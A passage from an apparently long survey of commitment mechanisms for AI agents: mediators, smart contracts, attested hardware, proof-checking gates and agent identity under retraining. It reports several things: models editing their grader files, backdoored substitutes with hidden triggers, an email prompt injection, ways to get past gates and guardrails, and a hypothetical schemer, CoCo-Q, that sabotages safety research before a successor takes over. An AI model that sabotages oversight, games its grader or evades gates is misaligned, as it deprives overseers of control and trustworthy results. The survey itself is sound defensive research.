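| Secure hardware | Usually the program's owner | Anyone who can break the chip's protection | The program on one chip, while it keeps running |
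| Proof-checking gate | Any host with secure hardware | Anyone who can break the chip's protection | The limits on what the agent does, but not the agent |

### Mediators

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) define a mediator as a reliable party that can ask players for the right to play on their behalf and that follows a rule fixed in advance. It cannot force anyone to sign up, and players who don't sign up make their own moves. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma the mediator cooperates for both players if both sign up, and defects for a player who signs up alone. A's payoffs are then:

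| What A does | B signs up | B defects directly | B cooperates directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs up | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Defects directly | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Cooperates directly | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Signing up with the mediator never gives A less than the alternatives, and it gives A more if B signs up too. A doesn't have to read B's program or predict what B will do, because the mediator makes the moves itself, based on who has signed up. After signing up, A has no move left to change.

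Two players who both defect directly are still in equilibrium, since neither gains by signing up alone. Monderer and Tennenholtz therefore focus on outcomes that are also stable when groups of players switch together. Mutual defection fails this test because both players would gain by signing up together. Mutual cooperation through the mediator passes, since no other outcome gives both players more than 3. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that mediators can make desirable outcomes stable in this sense in a wide class of games.

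Carrying out the mediator's threat doesn't hurt the players who signed up here, because defecting is also the best reply to a defector. In other games, punishment can hurt them. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) gives an example in which people reserve tables at restaurants. If one person doesn't sign up, a mediator that punishes as hard as it can sends everyone else to the restaurant that person chose, which leaves the people it acts for much worse off.

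The players also have to agree on the mediator's rule. In *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for language models, each player proposes a rule listing the mediator's action for every possible number of sign-ups, and the players then vote to approve or reject each proposal. With two players and two actions there are four such rules, and only the one in the example above supports cooperation. If the mediator cooperates for a player who signs up alone, the other player can defect and get 5.

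*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) uses a similar vote in a simulated market. If both parties to a trade sign up, the mediator executes it and neither can cheat. If only one does, the mediator applies a fallback that the agents have voted on. The agents are told that cancelling the trade prevents exploitation but may discourage use of the mediator. Suppose an honest trade is worth 3, a cancelled one 1, and being cheated 0. If the other party never signs up but trades honestly with probability h, an honest trader expects 3h from an ordinary trade and 1 from signing up, because the trade is cancelled. The trader therefore has a reason to avoid the mediator whenever h is above 1/3.

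Ondras's *Lean-Verified Handshake* adapts the idea to language models, whose reasoning other agents can't inspect. It requires every agent to act through a wrapper that binds it to the move it has announced. Announcing cooperation is then never worse than announcing defection, as with signing up in the table above. The proof assistant Lean has checked the wrapper's properties.

Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that the mediator is reliable. But A could bribe the operator, just as it could bribe a third party that held its deposit. A mediator therefore replaces the risk that A will change its program with the risk that the operator will misbehave.

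### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a network of computers that all execute the same code and agree on the result. On most blockchains, anyone can read a contract's code, and its creator can't control how it runs after publishing it. If a contract holds A's money or makes A's move, A can't simply swap in another program after B has read it.

Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, study how games change when players can make absolute commitments. A player makes one by irrevocably removing some of its own later options, and which options it removes can depend on the other players' commitments. A contract can check whether the other player has published exactly the text it demands, so it doesn't have to work out what the other contract will do. Tennenholtz's copy-matching program makes the same kind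 of check.

Commitments of this kind can make otherwise empty threats credible. In one of Landis and Schwartzbach's examples, a player has a coin and can give it to a second player, who can then trigger nuclear annihilation. Without commitments, the first player keeps the coin, because the second would never carry out the threat. If the second player can first publish a contract that triggers annihilation unless the coin arrives, the first player hands it over.

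In the Prisoner's Dilemma, absolute commitments make cooperation possible but favour whoever commits first. As in the commitment race between two texts, B does best to accept a contract that A has already published, even a lopsided one. Making a contract unchangeable therefore secures unfair deals as well as fair ones.

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when players can make these commitments, whatever order they commit in. They count only equilibria in which players would want to carry out their threats when the time came. Testing for resilience is computationally easy in two-player games where both players see every move, but hard in general, even for some three-player games.

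They compare two contracts for selling an item, both of which hold the buyer's money until delivery. In the first, which Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari designed for digital items, the seller publishes a hash of the item, and both sides pay a deposit. If the buyer disputes the delivered item, the contract hashes it and compares that hash with the published one. A buyer who disputes the correct item loses the deposit as well as the price.

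Suppose the item is worth 10 to the buyer, the price is 5 and the deposit is 2. The buyer normally gains 5. But the seller can first commit to delivering the wrong item unless the buyer commits to disputing the right one. A buyer who refuses gets the money back and gains nothing. A buyer who complies receives the item, disputes it and loses the deposit, but still gains 3. The seller gets the same amount as in an honest sale, so Landis and Schwartzbach have to assume that the seller likes to hurt the buyer when doing so is free. With these numbers, the threat would fail if the deposit were above 5. In the contract's full version, however, the seller can also threaten to submit garbage, and the threat then works no matter how large the deposit is.

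The seller can do this only because the buyer can commit too. If only the seller could commit, the buyer would decide after delivery, when accepting the right item is clearly better, and the seller could not demand anything else. As in Schelling's theory of bargaining, the power to bind oneself is not always an advantage, and here the buyer's power to do so gives the seller something to demand.

The second contract refers disputes to an outside judge, which programmers call an oracle, and either side must pay a deposit to take part. The contract is resilient even if the judge is sometimes wrong, provided the deposit is neither too small nor too large. For a judge that errs 10% of the time, the deposit must be between one ninth of the price and nine times the price. A seller who forces the buyer to dispute a correct item now risks losing the case. The buyer also does better by letting the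 seller carry out the threat than by giving in.

Commitments can also harm someone who was never threatened. In another of Landis and Schwartzbach's examples, A lets either B or C make the final choice. The players rank the four outcomes as follows, with 1 as the best:

| Outcome | A's rank | B's rank | C's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chooses C, who goes left | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| A chooses C, who goes right | 4 | 4 | 2 |
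| A chooses B, who goes left | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A chooses B, who goes right | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Without commitments, A chooses B, who goes left, which is best for both B and C. If A can commit first and B second, A can threaten to choose C unless B commits to going right. C would go right, which is worst for B, so B gives in. A gets its favourite outcome and C gets its worst. C can prevent this by committing before A to go left if A makes the threat, because B would then rather refuse. C can't prevent it by committing last. Landis and Schwartzbach prove more generally that letting additional players commit never makes a vulnerable game resilient.

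Landis and Schwartzbach had earlier studied a case where most players benefit. People pay a miner, the operator who assembles the next block of transactions, to include theirs. The first person to commit can get their own transaction included for free and force the others into a lottery for the remaining space, which leaves everyone except the miner better off.

### Replacing a contract after a vote

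Whether a smart contract is irrevocable depends on the rules of the network that runs it. Tornado Cash is a service on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes payments to hide where they came from. Its token holders could vote on proposals, each a contract at a particular address. If a proposal passed, the governance system ran whatever contract was at that address and gave it full powers over the system.

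In May 2023 an attacker submitted a proposal and claimed that it worked like an earlier one that had passed. After voters approved it, the attacker made the proposal's contract delete itself and published different code at the same address. The governance system ran the new code, which gave the attacker enough votes to control later decisions.

This was a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw involving a contract's address rather than a file's name. The voters could have noticed the instruction that let the contract delete itself, but the text they approved did not include the replacement code.

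In March 2024 Ethereum changed the rule that made this possible. A contract that executes the deletion instruction now hands over its money but keeps its code, unless it does so in the same transaction that created it. This prevents the Tornado Cash method of replacing code. It also changed the behavior of contracts already published, so a player who relies on a contract depends on the network's future rules as well as on the contract's text.

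Many contracts also allow replacement by design. In a common arrangement, a small fixed contract passes every request on to a second one, whose address an administrator can change. The fixed contract's text stays the same when the address changes. To rely on the contract, B has to read the stored address as well as the text, and find out who can change the address.

### Secure hardware

A player can also run its program on its own machine, using a processor that isolates part of its memory even from the machine's owner and operating system. Remote attestation lets B check from a distance what is running there:

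1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in the chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. A loads a program into the isolated memory, and the chip computes a hash of it.
3. The program creates its own pair of keys and keeps the private one inside the isolated memory.
4. B sends a new random number.
5. The chip signs a statement containing the hash, B's number and the program's public key.
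6. B checks the signature, the manufacturer's certificate and the number, and compares the hash with that of the program it has read.

B's random number ensures that A isn't sending an old statement, and the program's own key connects the statement to what the program does later. If A shuts the program down and starts another, the new program won't have the private key. If moves count only when signed with that key, A can't make the move in the program's place. This is the same remedy as opening a file before checking it, because B has checked the thing that will act.

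Attestation alone does much less. If A can also move through an ordinary account whose password it knows, A can ignore the attested program. A can also switch the machine off, so the players need a rule for a move that never arrives. The attestation covers only the program on that chip, so it can't show that nothing else is running for A.

Schlegel and Sun list the main weaknesses of such hardware. Attackers have extracted secrets by timing a program's use of fast memory, by exploiting instructions that a processor runs early on a guess that they will be needed, and by observing which memory addresses a program reads. Programmers can disguise the pattern of addresses and reduce some of the other leaks by writing code carefully. Speed is less of an obstacle. Schlegel and Sun cite a slowdown of at most 7% for AI models on one generation of Nvidia's chips.

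Leaks matter even if B has already read the program, because the keys are also secret. If A learns the program's key, it can sign a defecting move itself, and if it learns the chip's key, it can sign a false statement that the chip is running any program A chooses. A owns the machine, so it can take its time trying to extract the keys. B also has to trust the manufacturer not to misuse or lose its own keys.

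Attesting one program also gives little assurance about the others it works with. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* describes a system that keeps a developer's AI agent private but proves to users that a public guardrail, a program meant to block unsafe responses, ran before each response. A malicious developer can still design the agent, which users cannot inspect, to get past the guardrail.

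### Committing to forget

Secure hardware can also stop a reader from using what it learns. Schlegel and Sun model this as a pill that makes a player forget chosen information, and the other players can see the player take it. They first apply this to a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described. A buyer wants to see information before paying for it, but has no need to pay after seeing it. If the buyer can commit to forgetting the information unless it pays, the seller can safely show it.

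A person can't prove that they have forgotten information, and an AI agent might keep a hidden copy. On secure hardware, a program that both sides have checked can read the information, decide whether to buy it, and delete it if it decides not to. The same arrangement would help A keep a successor's code hidden from B. A checked program could read the code, report only whether it meets the agreed condition, and then delete it.

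Schlegel and Sun also expect forgetting to help in bargaining, where players sometimes hold out to protect a reputation for toughness. A player who has forgotten the earlier offers has no reputation to protect. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not test whether real agents bargain better.

### Checking each action

Smart contracts and attestation ordinarily hold a program in place so that B can rely on it. B often doesn't care which program A runs, as long as A's actions respect their agreement. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, let the agent change freely and fix only the program that checks its actions:

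1. The parties write a contract in a formal language. It contains clauses that must hold at every moment, and usually a goal and a deadline.
2. The agent runs inside an isolated environment called the Airlock. It can affect whatever the contract covers only by using a list of approved tools.
3. With every use of a tool, the agent submits a proof that the clauses will hold throughout the action.
4. The Airlock works out for itself what the agent has to prove. It carries out the action only if the proof is correct, and otherwise returns an error.

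Anyone can host an Airlock, because both parties use remote attestation to check its software before they sign. The agent has the harder job of finding the proofs, and the Airlock only checks them. George Necula introduced this division of labour in the 1990s for programs that come with a proof of their own safety.

Suppose the agent sees v and wants to take action i. Let C(s) mean that the clauses hold in state s, and let D(i, s, s′) mean that the action could pass through state s′ if it starts from s. The agent has to prove, for all s and s′:

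if s looks like v to the agent, C(s) and D(i, s, s′), then C(s′)

The proof therefore covers everything the agent can't see and every result that the model of the tool allows. The agent must also prove that the model covers the action, because an action with no modelled results would otherwise meet the condition automatically.

In Ciliberto and colleagues' main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange three nights away and a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7, and send the family's passport only to the consulate. The Airlock holds the passport and a €300 payment for the agency. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so no correct proof exists and the Airlock refuses the booking. The AI model that both sides chose as judge then rates the hotel 5, and gives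 the same rating when asked again. The agent instead books a hotel rated 8 for €900.

Later, an email tells the agent to send the passport to a stranger's address, and the agent tries. The Airlock blocks this too, without having to recognise the email as an attack. The agent also claims its payment too early and fails, because it can't prove that the family has a visa. Once the trip is booked and the visa granted, the agent can prove it has reached the goal, and the Airlock pays the €300 without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the €300 back.

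The world may still change after the agent observes it, while the agent is preparing its proof. The agent therefore states how many of the Airlock's control steps may pass before the action, and proves that the action will be safe after any number up to that limit. If more steps pass, the Airlock doesn't carry out the action. During a control step, the Airlock can wait, correct a problem or end the contract without the agent's help.

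Suppose an agent may spend €100 on rented computers that cost €2 a minute and take up to five minutes to shut down. If control steps are ten minutes apart, the Airlock has to stop the computers once the bill exceeds €70, because waiting for the next step and then shutting down could add €30.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold throughout the contract for every agent, including a malicious one, so A's owner can retrain or replace the agent between any two actions without B having to inspect it again. B also doesn't have to decide whether a retrained agent is still the same agent, a question that a scheme for identifying agents that learn would have to resolve. The contract can require the Airlock to begin settling or refunding by a fixed date, which prevents the agent from putting off a repayment forever.

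The proof depends on assumptions about everything except the agent's intentions. The checker must accept only valid proofs, the models of the tools must cover everything that can happen, and the Airlock's records must describe the world correctly. For example, a payment provider might charge more than the limit it was given. The agent must also have no other way to affect whatever the contract covers. If it can use the bank account directly, it can spend money without following the spending clauses. If any of these conditions fails, the Airlock can check every proof correctly and still let the agent break the agreement.

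The clauses can also leave out something the parties wanted. A contract that requires a flight and a hotel, but not matching dates, allows an agent to book a useless trip and collect its payment. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that AI systems could search for such cases before the parties sign. They also warn that enforceable agreements can make threats more credible and help parties cooperate at the expense of outsiders, as A did at C's expense in Landis and Schwartzbach's example.

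So far, the evidence for the system is mathematical. Ciliberto and colleagues checked the definitions and proofs in Lean, but they report no experiments, and the travel contract is an illustration. Nobody has yet measured how often agents can find the proofs they need, how long this takes, or what it costs compared with other safeguards. The researchers propose that future tests measure these things and count completed tasks as well as violations, since a system that refused every action would never break a contract.

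## Commitments that must survive learning and retraining

The surest way to keep a program to a commitment is never to change it, but people who use AI agents usually want them to learn, which requires change. If A and B tie their agreement to the exact code that B read, every repair breaks the agreement, but if they tie it only to "A's agent", B can't tell when the commitment has lapsed.

Suppose A's agent is a language model that helps manage a fund A shares with B. A has promised that the agent will use the fund only to pay their joint bills. The model's developer releases a new version every month, and between releases the agent stores memories and acquires tools. A and B could try to keep one of three things fixed: the agent's code and weights, a property of its behaviour, or a limit on what it is authorised to do.

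| What stays fixed | Effect of a monthly update | What B must check each month | How B can still lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and weights | Always breaks it | The whole new version | B approves a version it doesn't understand |
| A property of behaviour | May break it | Whether the new version still has the property | The agent defects in a situation B didn't test |
| A limit on authority | None, if the limit sits outside the model | Whether the same limit is in force | The agent does harm within the limit, or does nothing |

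### Fixing the code and weights

A hash of the weights identifies one version exactly. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Governed Individuation* that an identity defined this way can't survive the first update. In the example, B's inspection is out of date within a month.

An agent can also gain new powers while its weights stay the same. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) describes an agent that is certified to write and test code and then adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Zhou proposes a certificate that includes a hash of the agent's full list of tools, with each tool's version, code and permissions. The agent can use its credentials only while its current list produces the same hash, so a new tool voids the certificate until a person or organisation signs a new one. New memories and conversations don't void the certificate. An agent with ten tools that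 each change weekly would need about 520 certificate operations a year. The computer time is negligible, but Zhou doesn't count the time people would spend deciding whether to sign.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, keep a record of every version. They hash together the agent's program, its configuration, the user responsible for it and a random number. The configuration can include the weights, prompts, tool permissions and safety policy. When the agent changes, its user or operator signs a digest of the update, and the next commitment is:

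C(v + 1) = H(C(v), Δ(v + 1), σ(v + 1))

Here H is the hash function, Δ is the digest of the update and σ is the signature. Because each commitment contains the one before it, nobody can remove or reorder an update without detection once the latest commitment is public.

The agent proves at startup that it has loaded the registered version, and it keeps a log that auditors can check in batches. In a dispute, it may have to produce a stronger proof about a particular interaction. Zhang and colleagues concede that proving every step of a language model's reasoning takes too much computation for routine use. In their prototype, producing a proof took 39 to 48 seconds, and checking it took about 70 milliseconds regardless of how many earlier steps it covered, up to the 32 they tried. Increasing the data in the last step from 1 to 16 kilobytes raised the time to produce a proof to about three minutes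 but didn't change the time to check it. These tests measured only the computation the proofs require.

With such a record, A can no longer replace its agent unnoticed, as long as B checks the version immediately before relying on it. B learns that the agent is now at version 7 and who signed for the change, but not whether version 7 will keep the promise. The parties could agree to suspend the agreement at each update until B approves the new version, but A could then escape the agreement whenever it liked by installing an update.

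### Rerunning a model to catch a substitute

A might also run a different model under the registered name. To detect this without special hardware, B can rerun the declared model on a recorded input and compare the result with the original output. Checking every output this way takes at least as much computing as the original work.

Zhou tested the comparison on nine models from seven providers, using 100 prompts and turning off the setting that adds randomness. The score was the share of positions at which two outputs had the same character. Two runs of the same model scored 0.538 on average, and runs of different models scored 0.114, though Zhou uses a figure of about 0.06 elsewhere. Same-model scores varied widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987 against itself, while Kimi K2.5 scored 0.169, not far above the average for two different models.

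Zhou's best cut-off for telling the same model from a different one was 0.146. At that cut-off, the rate of wrongly rejecting the genuine model and the rate of wrongly accepting a different one add up to about 43%, so B can't conclude much from one comparison.

Many comparisons give a stronger result. If a model passes n checks on randomly chosen prompts, then with 99% confidence it would fail on at most a fraction 1 − 0.01^(1/n) of similar prompts. This bound is about 9% after 50 checks and 2.3% after 200. But the genuine model must also pass every check. If it passes each one with probability 0.9, it passes 50 in a row only 0.5% of the time, so the guarantee is useful only for models that give almost exactly the same output each time.

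The remaining few per cent may also include the one request that matters. If A's substitute behaves differently only on the one request in a thousand that would let it empty the fund, it passes all 50 checks 95% of the time. Duclaux and colleagues used this weakness of black-box testing as their example of undetectable deviations.

Zhou found cruder substitutes easy to catch. Zhou fine-tuned three open models to misbehave when a hidden trigger appeared, and the checks detected the altered models at least 90% of the time in each of 357 test configurations. The fine-tuning also changed the models' ordinary answers, and the altered and original models scored only 0.057 when compared with each other. Zhou expects that subtler methods could make substitutes harder to detect.

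This sensitivity is a drawback for an agent that changes every month. A legitimate update is also likely to change the model's ordinary answers, so B can't use the check to tell the developer's new release from an attacker's substitute. B can use it to confirm that a particular version ran, but only while B can still access that version.

### Fixing how the agent behaves

B doesn't need the weights to stay the same if every version treats the fund the same way. For a short program, B could ask for a proof of this. For a large neural network, B would probably have to test each new version. As with replay checks, a version that passes 200 tests could still misuse the fund on up to 2.3% of similar requests. That estimate assumes that the tests resemble the requests the agent will meet, and that the developer hasn't trained the model to pass them.

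Learning itself might preserve cooperation in some settings. *Parametric Open Source Games* studies players who choose numerical parameters instead of program texts, where each player's behaviour can depend on the other's parameters. For one family of two-player games, it derives an exact threshold at which selfish learning starts to lead towards cooperation instead of defection.

A simplified version with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows why there is a threshold. If A cooperates with probability p and B with probability q, A's average payoff is:

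1 − p + 4q − pq

Suppose A adjusts its parameters so that p rises slightly, and B's agent responds to the new parameters by raising q by r times as much. The rise in p costs A 1 + q per unit, and the rise in q brings A 4 − p per unit. When both players cooperate with the same probability p, A therefore gains by cooperating more if:

r > (1 + p) / (4 − p)

The right-hand side is 1/4 when nobody cooperates and 2/3 when everybody does. If r is above 2/3, two selfish learners who start at the same probability both move towards full cooperation. If r is below 1/4, they move towards defection. In between, they settle on a mixture, so when r is 1/2, for example, each ends up cooperating two thirds of the time.

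The result depends on B's agent reading A's current parameters. If it read them last month and doesn't look again, r is zero, and selfish learning leads A to defect.

### Fixing what the agent may do

Qin and colleagues let an agent's model weights, memory and skills change freely and fix only its authority. The agent's operator writes down its mandate, the actions it must never take and the most authority it may use. A hash of this document serves as the agent's identity, and anyone can recompute it each time the agent starts. A gate then checks every action the agent proposes. The agent may tighten its own limits without permission, but loosening them requires the operator's signature and changes the hash.

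The gate classifies an action by its effect, because an agent can give a harmful action a harmless name. It estimates which permissions the action would need, such as reading secrets or writing to certain files, and allows the action only if the operator has granted all of them. Some combinations of permissions need their own rule. An agent allowed to read a password and send messages could leak the password in a message, so the gate has to treat sending secret data outside the system as a separate effect.

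Qin and colleagues prove that the probability that the agent ever exceeds its authority is at most:

δ(estimate) + δ(bypass) + δ(forgery)

These are the probabilities that the gate underestimates an effect, that something bypasses the gate, and that someone forges the hash or a signature. Nothing the agent has learned appears in the formula. The proof assumes that the parts of the agent that learn cannot write to the gate, the document or the stored signatures.

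Qin and colleagues tested the gate on two language models of about 7 billion parameters. The models had to repair faulty code and were repeatedly told that it was still failing. Without the gate, one model tried to edit the file that graded it in 27% of runs and the other in 31%, and both tried in all 12 runs on their hardest task. None of the edits produced a passing result. With the gate, no forbidden action went through, which Qin and colleagues describe as a consequence of the design, not an estimate.

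Qin and colleagues' attack on the gate is more informative. They made 32 attempts to get a forbidden action past it, using misleading labels, file aliases and changes made between the check and the use. A filter that checked names let through 75% of the attempts. A version that worked out which file a path referred to let through 25%. A third version, which also checked which file the program actually opened, removed the time-of-check to time-of-use flaw and let none through. These results cover a restricted set of file operations. Qin and colleagues don't claim to have a reliable gate for arbitrary actions, and they note that no general method can provide one.

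In the example, the limit could restrict payments from the fund to a list of joint creditors. The developer could then update the model every month, and B would only have to confirm the hash and the gate. The Airlock that Ciliberto and colleagues designed works similarly, but it requires the agent to prove that each action is safe.

The arrangement protects B from the agent's learning but not from A. If A is the operator, A can sign a wider limit and then spend the fund. B could require both parties to sign any such change. A limit only forbids actions, so a promise to pay the bills also needs a deadline, like the one in an Airlock contract.

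### When the promiser doesn't control the updates

A made the promise about the fund, but the developer changes the model. A may not know what an update altered, or even that one took place. For a closed model or tool, Zhou's certificate can include only the public description, such as the name, version and interface, and the provider could change the model or tool behind that description.

A penalty on A works poorly in this case. A deposit of 2 points discourages A from replacing its agent on purpose, but the developer loses nothing if an update breaks the promise, and may not know the fund exists. A would need its own contract with the developer, such as one that keeps the current version available until the agreement with B ends. Or A and B could have someone other than the developer run the gate, so that the promise doesn't depend on what the developer does to the model.

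The agent may also make a promise that its developer relies on, as in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025). Early schemers are AI systems that secretly pursue goals their developer didn't intend but are still too weak to have much chance of taking control. In the post's story, a model called CoCo-Q quietly sabotages safety research in March 2028, and its more capable successor, CoCo-R, is deployed that December and eventually takes over. Redwood Research suggests that the developer could have offered to give money to a foundation that serves CoCo-Q's interests if CoCo-Q stopped the sabotage, demonstrated how it was misaligned and reported the security holes it knew of.

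### Can a model promise for its successor?

The post gives several reasons why CoCo-Q couldn't guarantee CoCo-R's conduct. The two may have different goals, especially if the developer changes the training data between versions. They can't reach an agreement in advance, because CoCo-R doesn't exist yet. CoCo-Q could try to influence its successor's training, but it would have to do so in secret and with little feedback, and the developer had already failed at the same task when it trained CoCo-Q. The same reasons might lead CoCo-Q to prefer a deal with the developer. The deal therefore covers only CoCo-Q's own conduct, which includes helping the developer guard against CoCo-R.

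CoCo-Q may have trouble keeping even this promise, because it works in many separate conversations and by default forgets the one in which it agreed. The developer could put a summary of the deal into every later prompt. Redwood Research thinks that training the model on documents about the negotiation is probably the best option. That training would have to carry the promise from one conversation to the next, and it might fail because the model might not believe in other conversations that it had made a deal. The model might also have agreed for no particular reason, or only one of the characters it can adopt might be a schemer.

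### Can a developer promise not to retrain?

Redwood Research's proposed deal depends on further training and doesn't include such a promise. The developer would pay the AI system, but because an AI can't sign a contract, a foundation's trustees would hold the money and act on the AI's behalf. They would invest most of the money until better tools could examine the stored weights and records and show whether the model had kept its side of the deal.

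A developer could also make a more modest promise to preserve CoCo-Q. It can store one copy of the weights unchanged while it trains another, so it would not have to give up the right to update the model it sells. CoCo-Q could not check after its retirement whether the developer had kept the promise, so it would have to trust the developer or the trustees.

The same problem affects payment, since the model has to reveal itself before it gets paid. If the model loses 10 by revealing itself and thinks there is a 20% chance that the developer will pay, it would accept only an offer worth more than 50. Redwood Research notes that the developer can offer more to make up for the model's doubts, but that an implausibly large offer is itself harder to believe. It recommends paying at once for improvements that the developer can verify immediately, which builds a record of kept promises. It also suggests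 that developers agree never to lie to a model in messages containing a marker only they can produce.

*Agenda*, an undated proposal for trading with partly misaligned AI systems, adds a "negotiation box". Each side sends a delegate into a secure environment, the delegates publish their agreement or failure to agree, and the box then erases their memories. Like the forgetting that Schlegel and Sun studied, the erasure lets the AI disclose its plans more safely. *Agenda* also recommends escrow, digital signatures and a record of honouring deals. It notes that a reputation protects a deal only if breaking the deal would gain less than the reputation is worth, so this safeguard weakens as the stakes rise.

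*Agenda* asks who a developer would be making a deal with, since a language model can adopt many characters and it isn't clear whether the developer should reward the model or the character that negotiated. In one example, a character that enjoys swearing at users offers to identify itself if it may write some profane blog posts on the side. If an update removed that character, the developer would have no one to hold to the agreement. *Agenda* suggests that an organisation or a trust fund could represent an AI's interests over time. Such a body could collect what the developer owed, but it couldn't make the next version of the model keep the old one's promises.

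### Language models that write programs for each other

These proposals concern what a changing agent could be made to do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, observed what language models do when they can revise their programs. They first tested whether models understand such programs by asking them to predict whether each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time when the programs' names were hidden and 84% of the time when every name in the code was scrambled.

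Copies of one model, Kimi K2, then wrote programs for two games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each pair of programs played ten rounds. In the other game, the programs collected coins on a grid. After each set of ten rounds, the models saw the results and their opponent's code and wrote new programs, ten times in all. Some models were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and some to use deception where it helped.

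The models revised their programs in response to each other. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used GPT-4o as a judge, and it rated only 9.9% of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one. The models told to deceive tried most often to exploit weaknesses and were the only ones that regularly wrote misleading code, but they did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulation where the more successful types became more common, a population of honest models and a population of deceptive models were each stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the coin game, the models that simply maximised their payoff took over.

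The programs read their opponent's code most in the first set of rounds and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, often just copying the opponent's last move. This makes sense in a repeated game, where a player can punish a defection in the next round without reading any code, but we can learn little from it about the one-shot dilemma.

The experiment also gave models no way to show one program and run another. Each model wrote its new program after studying the opponent's old one, but when the new programs ran, each received the other's current code. The results therefore don't show whether a model would switch programs after inspection if it could, or whether its opponent would anticipate the switch. The model's weights also stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't show how retraining affects the programs a model writes. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner list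 the assumption of perfect transparency among their limitations.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) turn program revision into a learning method in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*. A language model reads the opponent's program, which stays fixed during the revision, and improves its own using the payoffs and automatic tests of whether the code works. They report success in several coordination games and in a task where players gather food together. Players in these games mostly want the same outcome, so neither has much to gain by switching programs after the other has read its program.

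An experimenter could test the gap directly by having two models play the staged game, varying the points lost by replacing a program and the chance of detection, and comparing the models' choices with the thresholds of 2 points and 1/2. Retraining one model after it had shown its program would test whether a promise written by one version survives in the next.
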